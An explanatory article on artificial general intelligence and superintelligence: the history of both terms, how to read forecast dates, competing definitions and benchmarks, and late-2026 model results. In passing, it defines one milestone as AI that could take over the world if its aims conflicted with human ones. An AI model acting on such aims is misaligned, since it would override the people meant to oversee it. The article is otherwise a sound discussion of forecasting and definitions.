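# Artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence: how they differ and when experts expect each

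## What the two terms mean and how to read a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, far exceeds human ability across virtually all of them. Both terms require breadth as well as skill, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is neither. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), rules out the company's own AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) for the same reason.

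The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an everyday example of general intelligence in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). Robots can already load a dishwasher. If a dog licked the plates, a machine with general intelligence would notice the change and rinse them again, even if nobody had prepared it for that situation.

Superintelligence is harder to picture than AGI. If a patient's illness had defeated every specialist at a large hospital, even working together, an AGI would add one more competent doctor, or many more, since software is easy to copy. A superintelligence could find what they had all missed, provided the evidence was there. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, compares dealing with such a system to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

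### Where the terms came from

The statistician I. J. Good described a superintelligence decades before that word came into common use. He defined it as a machine that would "far surpass" even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

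The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, to warn that new technologies could set off unstable arms races. Gubrud used the phrase to mean AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which can reason with general knowledge and replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud did not expect AI to stay at the human level for long. Because machines do not tire and a factory can produce copies that don't need twenty years of schooling, Gubrud argued that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability".

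The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to annoy researchers whose work it excluded. According to Goertzel's blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), a former employee, Shane Legg, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", which implied that all other AI was weak and which philosophers already used for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book, published as *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), gave the field its name. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. A workshop was held in 2006, and a yearly conference series began in 2008. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research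 Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that many researchers had kept their AGI ambitions private for fear of what colleagues would think.

Most later definitions of "superintelligence" descend from one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wide readership.

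### What a date stands for

A careful forecaster thinks in terms of a probability distribution, a set of chances spread over many years, rather than a single date. The date in the headline is one number taken from that distribution. Here is an invented example of a forecast for some AI milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
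|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 6% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2029, but the forecaster thinks that year is nearly three times as likely to end without the milestone as with it. The median, the date by which the running total reaches 50%, is the end of 2033, four years after the most likely year. "50% by 2033" means even odds that the milestone will have come by the end of that year, perhaps much earlier. The chance that it comes in 2033 itself is 4%.

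Percentiles work the same way. The running total passes 10% during 2028, so the 10th percentile falls in that year. It reaches 90% at the end of 2060. The forecaster's 80% interval runs between those two dates, which leaves a one in five chance that the truth lies outside it. The forecast has no average date, because it puts some weight on "never".

AI forecasts are often skewed like this, with an early peak and a long late tail. One reason is that a slowdown moves the date more than an equivalent speedup does. If a milestone needs a fixed amount of further progress and is expected in eight years, it will arrive four years early at double the expected pace but eight years late at half the pace. Genewein and colleagues add that where growth compounds, the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

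A real distribution looks much like the invented one. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and pulls far ahead of people. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces Kokotajlo's then-current forecast for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has since revised these figures. Ord objects to shortening such a distribution to "four years", because almost everyone will hear "between three and five" and will count the forecast as wrong soon after the named year has passed.

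That has already happened to *AI 2027*, before 2027 arrived. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, while Kokotajlo's median was already later by the time of publication. Newspapers then reported a retreat. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objects that the Washington Post compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. His median forecast for AGI did move later, from 2028 (as of April 2025) to December 2030 (as of January 2026), but that delay is a year shorter than the mismatched comparison implies.

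Some dates that people cite are neither a mode nor a median. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom says he will outline "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which sounds like a forecast of 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%, all things considered.

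Surveys ask each respondent for the date by which they see a 50% chance of the technology arriving, and report the middle respondent's answer, the median. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports medians for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly human-level AI: a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Such a pair of dates conveys the middle respondent's uncertainty but not how much the respondents disagreed with one another, which can be a great deal.

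### Possible, built and in use

A machine may be technically feasible before anyone builds it, and may exist for years before it changes much. In 1998, Bostrom distinguished being able to build a machine from building it, arguing that studies of what is physically feasible can show, at best, what will happen if people want it to, but not when. He was fairly confident that people would want superintelligence, because each step towards it is profitable and militaries have their own reasons to pursue it. But he thought strong political opposition was conceivable once machines came near the human level.

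Deployment can come years after an AI system is able to do a job. Suppose a system could do the work of every tax accountant in a country on the day its developer finishes testing it. Tax authorities might still insist on a human signature, insurers might refuse to cover its mistakes, and firms might take years to rebuild their procedures around it. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give dates a decade apart if some are predicting when machines *could* do the job and others when they *will be doing* it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, says in its short explainer *AGI* that the effect on wages and employment depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance. Genewein and colleagues set aside legal and regulatory constraints as matters beyond technical feasibility, so their discussion of the pace of AI progress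 concerns what machines will be able to do.

The wording of a milestone usually shows which of these a forecaster means. "Can perform", "could automate" and "is feasible" refer to capability. Phrases like "has replaced" and "has doubled economic growth" refer to use, which should normally be given a later date.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

An unconditional forecast gives the chance of an event, all things considered, while a conditional forecast gives the chance if some assumption holds. Repeating a conditional forecast's date without its assumption changes the forecast.

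The most common assumption behind a forecast date is that the event happens at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asked whether AI development would lead to computers or robots able to perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and asked only those who said yes when this would happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people in 100 say yes and half of those expect it within ten years. Then 30 in 100 expect it within ten years, and it would be wrong to report that half of the people surveyed do. In general, the chance of arrival by a given year equals the chance that the event ever happens times the chance that it comes by that year if it does happen.

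Other forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. To convert one into an unconditional forecast, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the forecast if one occurs. For example, if a forecaster gives a 60% chance by 2033 without a slowdown, a 20% chance with one, and a 25% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The forecaster could truthfully report either 60% or 50% by 2033, depending on whether the figure assumes no slowdown.

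A forecaster's median also moves later as years pass without the milestone. If 2029 ends without it, the invented forecaster in the table can rule out the three years through 2029, which held 26% of the probability. Half of the remaining 74% is now reached during 2038, so the median is five years later, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone hasn't happened yet. A median that keeps moving later is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the original forecast was bad.

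### Same word, different event

Forecast dates are comparable only if the forecasters mean the same thing by AGI or ASI, and often they don't. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* uses "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all of them. That is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues would still place it below ASI, which they require to outperform large, coordinated groups of experts. Someone who expects "AGI by 2028" in the median-human sense and someone who expects "AGI by 2035" in the top-expert sense may therefore expect the same capabilities at the same times.

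The two forecasts in Ord's essay are hard to compare because they are for different events. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI that matches top experts. Ord's is 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were at odds with human ones. Part of the eight-year gap may be a difference of opinion about the pace of AI, and part may be the wait between the two events, but the size of each part can't be worked out from the medians alone. Ord would also set the bar for AGI higher than a February 2026 article in *Nature*, which argued that the leading systems of the day already counted. By that article's definition AGI already exists, but a forecaster who says 2030 doesn't contradict the article if they are using a stricter definition.

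## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Nearly every definition of AGI compares a machine with people, but "human level" does not specify which tasks count, which people the machine must match, or how cheaply and reliably it must match them. For example, most people could not translate a Polish contract into English, while a professional translator might need a morning. Suppose a machine does it in a minute for a few pence, but reverses the meaning of a clause in one contract out of twenty. The machine is far better at the task than the average person, but a law firm might still be right to keep the translator.

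### Which tasks, which people, at what price

The companies that build AI disagree about which tasks an AI must be able to do to count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who writes that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. Google DeepMind requires only "most cognitive tasks", and OpenAI counts work that has economic value. Much of a nurse's work has economic value but is physical as well as cognitive, so it fits OpenAI's wording but not Google DeepMind's. Comforting a friend fits Google DeepMind's wording but not OpenAI's, because it takes social skill and is unpaid.

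None of these definitions specifies which people AI should be compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could be the best human at each task, an average one, or someone picked at random. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. METR instead reserves the term for AI that can take over almost all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. The choice of standard makes little difference for holding a conversation but a large one for designing a bridge, which a typical school leaver can't do. Genewein and colleagues note that the human standard also rises as better tools make people more capable, so they measure AGI against the performance of people today.

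Most definitions of artificial general intelligence don't include cost, but surveys of AI researchers define one milestone, high-level machine intelligence, as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Reliability matters because mistakes accumulate over a long task. Researchers often describe an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose a system has a horizon of ten hours at a 50% success rate, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/10. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about three and a quarter hours, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

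People can do better than this formula, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), because they notice when their work is going wrong and change course. A person and a machine with the same success rate on a one-day task could therefore have very different success rates on a one-month task. Very high reliability is also hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon at 99% reliability because this would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

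### Work, profit and growth

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to approve each step, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. "Most" is less precise, since it could refer to a majority of jobs, of hours worked or of wages paid, which are different thresholds.

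Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses an "Economic Turing Test", in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Fletcher and Khan report that Mann sets the threshold at passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money, and prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object to defining AGI by economic value. They argue that economic value may not capture everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have no clear price. They also argue that the definition mixes ability with use, because a system produces value only once someone puts it to work.

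Other definitions use economic results instead of ability. METR lists $100 billion in profits, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered as a threshold, and 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also make a great deal of money.

### Levels of performance

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system by its performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and by its generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

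| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI": none |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | "Expert AGI": none |
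| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Virtuoso AGI": none |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence": none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. The system does not have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help, because nobody can prepare it in advance for everything it will encounter. It can qualify through its performance on tests, without being deployed.

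The scale has no fixed list of tasks and no pass mark. Morris and colleagues expected that a general system would have to succeed on a very high share of tasks but probably not all, since people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a critic need only find things that people can typically do and the system can't. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality as well, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

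On this scale, Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Virtuoso AGI, which performs at the level of someone in the top 1% of a profession. Many other definitions fit Competent AGI, two levels lower, which performs at the level of a typical professional.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as Competent AGI, which they describe as median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is looser than the original definition of Competent AGI, which compares the machine with adults skilled in each task. The median adult, for example, knows almost no contract law, far less than the median adult who practises it. A machine could therefore easily outperform the median member of the general public and still fall short of Competent AGI as originally defined.

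### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The abilities follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. A grader works through sample tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. For long-term memory storage, for instance, a system can earn 4 points for learning associations, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall after a delay.

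| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's thoughts | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
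| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but both scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% overall with that zero, and would behave like a person with amnesia. They recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses the same weakness to argue against weighting the scores equally, and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

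One remedy is to change the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a family of averages, some of which fall sharply when any score is low. The geometric mean, for example, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 scores about 24% on the combined measure, which lets strength in one ability make up for less of the weakness in another than the arithmetic mean does.

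A harder problem is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that the long record of testing humans can't settle. For example, repeating a long list of digits backwards shows something about a person's memory in general, but may show only that a program can reverse a list.

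Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting the percentage of people each system beats in each of ten faculties. They do not combine the results into a total score. Their list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but has separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They write that a system above the human median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but they set no threshold for AGI. They also find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a full profile is not yet possible.

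### Testing the definitions on the models of late 2026

The leading public models of late 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, show how far these definitions diverge.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, at a 50% success rate on long, mostly software-related tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The mathematical results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which no typical mathematician could do, let alone a typical adult. According to Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found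 it in 88 hours.

Results on paid work are lower but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In its November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model.

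ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The relevant score depends on what one is testing. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

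The same models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR cautions that its time-horizon tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work and that agents have done worse on messy tasks.

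Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the difference using data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, partly because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses, but their direction is consistent with METR's caution.

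| Definition of AGI | Do the leading public models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| Median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Arguably, if the comparison is with the general public |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecidable without a list of tasks and a pass mark |
| 100% across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score; no, if memory storage is still at zero |
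| OpenAI's charter | No |
| Expert-level work, including months-long projects (METR) | No |

Current AI does not meet OpenAI's charter definition, even with physical work left out. The charter requires AI to outperform people, but the best model equals or beats the professional on only 41% of freelance projects. That figure is only a rough guide to the economy, because freelance projects are not a representative sample of all jobs. Including physical work makes the shortfall clearer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Current AI also falls far short of METR's definition, because a project that takes months is many times longer than 27 hours.

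It is less clear whether current systems qualify as Competent AGI. If the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index are typical of their trades, a system at their level should equal or beat them at least half the time, so 41% is a little short on that kind of work. On coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. There is no agreed way to weigh these results against each other, or against abilities that lack a good test.

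Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. That verdict is debatable on their own definition, because the median adult shares some of the failings METR found, such as being unable to design a useful evaluation of AI. A stronger argument for the verdict would cite things ordinary adults do easily, such as learning a job over several months and remembering what went wrong last time.

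Memory is also the obstacle on the ten-ability test. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds for missing memory. If a grader agrees, a model that loses everything it has learned when a session ends can't score more than 90%. In August 2026, the researchers' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models had no official score.

### Why the verdicts differ

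Researchers describe this mixture of strengths and weaknesses as "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces this description to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, so they could not easily tell in advance when to trust the system.

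Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as AGI can depend on how a definition combines those abilities. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people on seven of ten tasks but only 20% of people on the other three. It meets a definition that requires median human performance on most tasks, but not one that requires it on all of them. Its average percentile is 72.5, well above the human median despite the three failures. A system at the 55th percentile on every task would meet both definitions with a much lower average.

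Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, so an employer doesn't need to test their memory. That inference fails with AI, and each definition in effect tests different abilities. OpenAI's charter definition emphasizes paid work, while the ten-ability test gives as many points for storing memories as for all of mathematics.

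Part of the unevenness comes from training. Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Hendrycks and colleagues add that models are strongest where they have vast amounts of training data.

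*Cognitive Dark Matter* emphasizes missing abilities, above all metacognition. A student who gets a bad mark halfway through the term can work harder to make up for a weakness. An agent without metacognition may carry an early mistake through everything that follows. In 2025, Backlund and Petersson tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into loops it could not escape, and these failures had no clear link to how much text the model could process at once. Those models are now old, but the example shows how a system can be competent at each step of a job and still fail at the whole job.

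Under most of these definitions, a system becomes AGI when its weaker abilities reach the human standard. Because AI abilities are jagged, its strongest will by then be far beyond that standard, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models, such as GPT-4, were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn new tasks from a few examples. This argument defines AGI by generality alone. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was essential but replied that a model must also perform well enough. They did not consider a model general enough if it could write code or do arithmetic but was not reliably correct, and they placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition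 at the level they call Emerging AGI.

Other claims rest on a single outstanding ability. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Fletcher and Khan, who report the remark, object that matching people in one field is evidence of specialised competence rather than general intelligence. Search engines have long recalled more facts than any person, but nobody calls them AGI. Coding is stronger evidence than factual recall because a system that codes well can use programs to do many other things, but it doesn't test most of the ten abilities.

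Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of AGI as already here in December 2025, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did so in March 2026. Both were right if AGI means Emerging AGI, but on stricter definitions the evidence at the time was against them. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could match a professional on only one project in forty, far short of the definition in OpenAI's own charter. In March 2026, leading models failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every environment in it. Both objections have since become much weaker, so the same claims made at the end of 2026 would be much better supported, though still not on the charter definition.

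Some people have a financial or legal interest in how AGI is defined. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claims that GPT-4 and two later versions had achieved a form of AGI. According to Fletcher and Khan, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limits Microsoft's benefit from any AGI that OpenAI develops and requires independent experts to verify a declaration that AGI exists. Such a contract can give one side a reason to announce AGI early and the other a reason to dispute it, even when both know what the technology can do.

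### Whether to keep the term

Some researchers would rather not use AGI as a goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists competing definitions, including one that requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which other writers would call superintelligence. Fletcher and Khan argue that each company's definition directs attention to what suits its business, and that AGI is better understood as a contested area of research than as a milestone for a winning company to declare. A practical objection is that knowing whether an AI system is AGI would not help a hospital choose one, because the hospital needs to know how often the system misreads scans.

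The profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose are more informative than a yes-or-no answer, and are probably the better tool for describing today's systems. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive still needs a threshold. Because the ten percentiles in a profile rise at different speeds, the forecaster has to choose which levels count as AGI. If that choice is vague, nobody can later say whether the forecast was right. People who forecast for a living or run forecasting contests therefore write their own criteria for each question, as the expert panel LEAP and the prediction platform Metaculus do.

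A fixed threshold for AGI can prove to be a poor measure. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, once seemed a demanding test of machine intelligence. Morris and colleagues observe that language models pass some versions of it, and that in practice it often measures how easily people are fooled. Suleyman's proposed successor, which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, tests little besides commercial success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Passing all five would not prove that a system is AGI, although failing some of them may show that it is not.

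A forecast can be testable even if it uses an imperfect threshold for general intelligence. For example, the forecast "AI agents will match professionals on 80% of Remote Labor Index projects by the end of 2028" leaves out much of what people mean by general intelligence, but anyone could check it on the last day of 2028.

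## Definitions of superintelligence, from the best single expert to all humanity

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how many people the machine must outdo at once. The single-expert standard, the lowest in common use, requires it to be better than the best individual at virtually every cognitive task. The expert-group standard requires it to outdo a large, well-coordinated group of experts, and the all-humanity standard, everyone alive combined.

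### The best individual at every task

Good and Bostrom both required the machine to outdo the best individual minds by a wide margin. Good wrote that it must "far surpass" them, and Bostrom that it must be "much smarter." The top level of the scale by Morris and colleagues requires no such margin, so a system very slightly better than the world's best at everything would count as a superintelligence on that scale but not by Good's or Bostrom's definition.

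The single-expert standard has also entered politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser "most" instead of "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at 60 tasks in 100 and was hopeless at the rest would fit the press release but not the preamble. "All humans" most naturally means each human individually, as in "faster than all her rivals", though it could conceivably mean all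 humans combined.

For tasks that require a team, such as designing an airliner, the comparison is demanding only if the machine has to beat a team rather than the best individual. Nobody can design an airliner alone, so a machine could do better than any individual and still produce a design that no airline would buy.

### A research field working for ten years

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the expert-group standard. They imagine tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised field or a large corporation. These experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, in a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, the ASI would have to improve on 300,000 years of expert work within about a year.

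The definition favors the human group, whose members can be chosen from the whole world population. The group is judged by the best result it could achieve however it organized the work, even if one member did all of it. If every member had to contribute, a machine could count as superintelligent at fiction just by writing a better novel than 30,000 people could write together.

The definition specifies the year 2010 because better tools keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years of work from a 2010 starting point would not be enough to build one. The drawback of a fixed year is that a machine built in 2036 would benefit from twenty-six years of discoveries that the imagined group lacked at the start, so part of its lead would be due to the scientists who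 made those discoveries.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition with no fixed year, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would qualify once it did virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people helping. It would not qualify if, for example, doctors reviewing its diagnoses still caught mistakes. This bar is higher, perhaps much higher, because people equipped with AI might keep adding value long after the machine alone had overtaken unaided humans. They rejected the definition because it invites the misunderstanding that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer improve a system's work, someone would still have to direct it to uses that people find worthwhile. An ASI might list every possible treatment for a cancer, for example, but the patient would still have to decide whether an extra year of life was worth the side effects.

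Nobody can run the comparison the definition describes, because no such team of experts exists. The nearest substitute is to test a system on a problem that a real field has failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence of this kind for mathematics. But mathematicians never worked on the problem as one coordinated team of tens of thousands, and a result in mathematics shows little about other kinds of work, such as running a hospital.

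There is a wide gap between Google DeepMind's median-human AGI and its ASI. A system that was as good as a typical specialist in every field, but no better, would fall within it. Such a system would be far more capable than the median human and broader than any human, since nobody is a cardiologist, a tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a Korean translator at once. Yet on a question about heart disease, one copy would do no better than one cardiologist, so it could not outdo a large team of them. Genewein and colleagues write that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though below their own bar, and they don't name the level. Keep the Future Human calls it "expert-competitive" and ranks it below "full" AGI, which performs at the level of top experts. No human reaches the level of "full" AGI, which is closer to what a large collection of top experts would have if they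 could be combined into one mind.

### A measure that does not depend on people

A comparison with people gives no idea of how far beyond them a machine could go. Genewein and colleagues therefore ground their definitions in a measure that doesn't mention people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also worked on the Google DeepMind report, published it in 2007. It scores an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by its average performance across every task that a computer program could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. As a formula:

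Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ, such as a maze, a game of chess or a simulated economy, is a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

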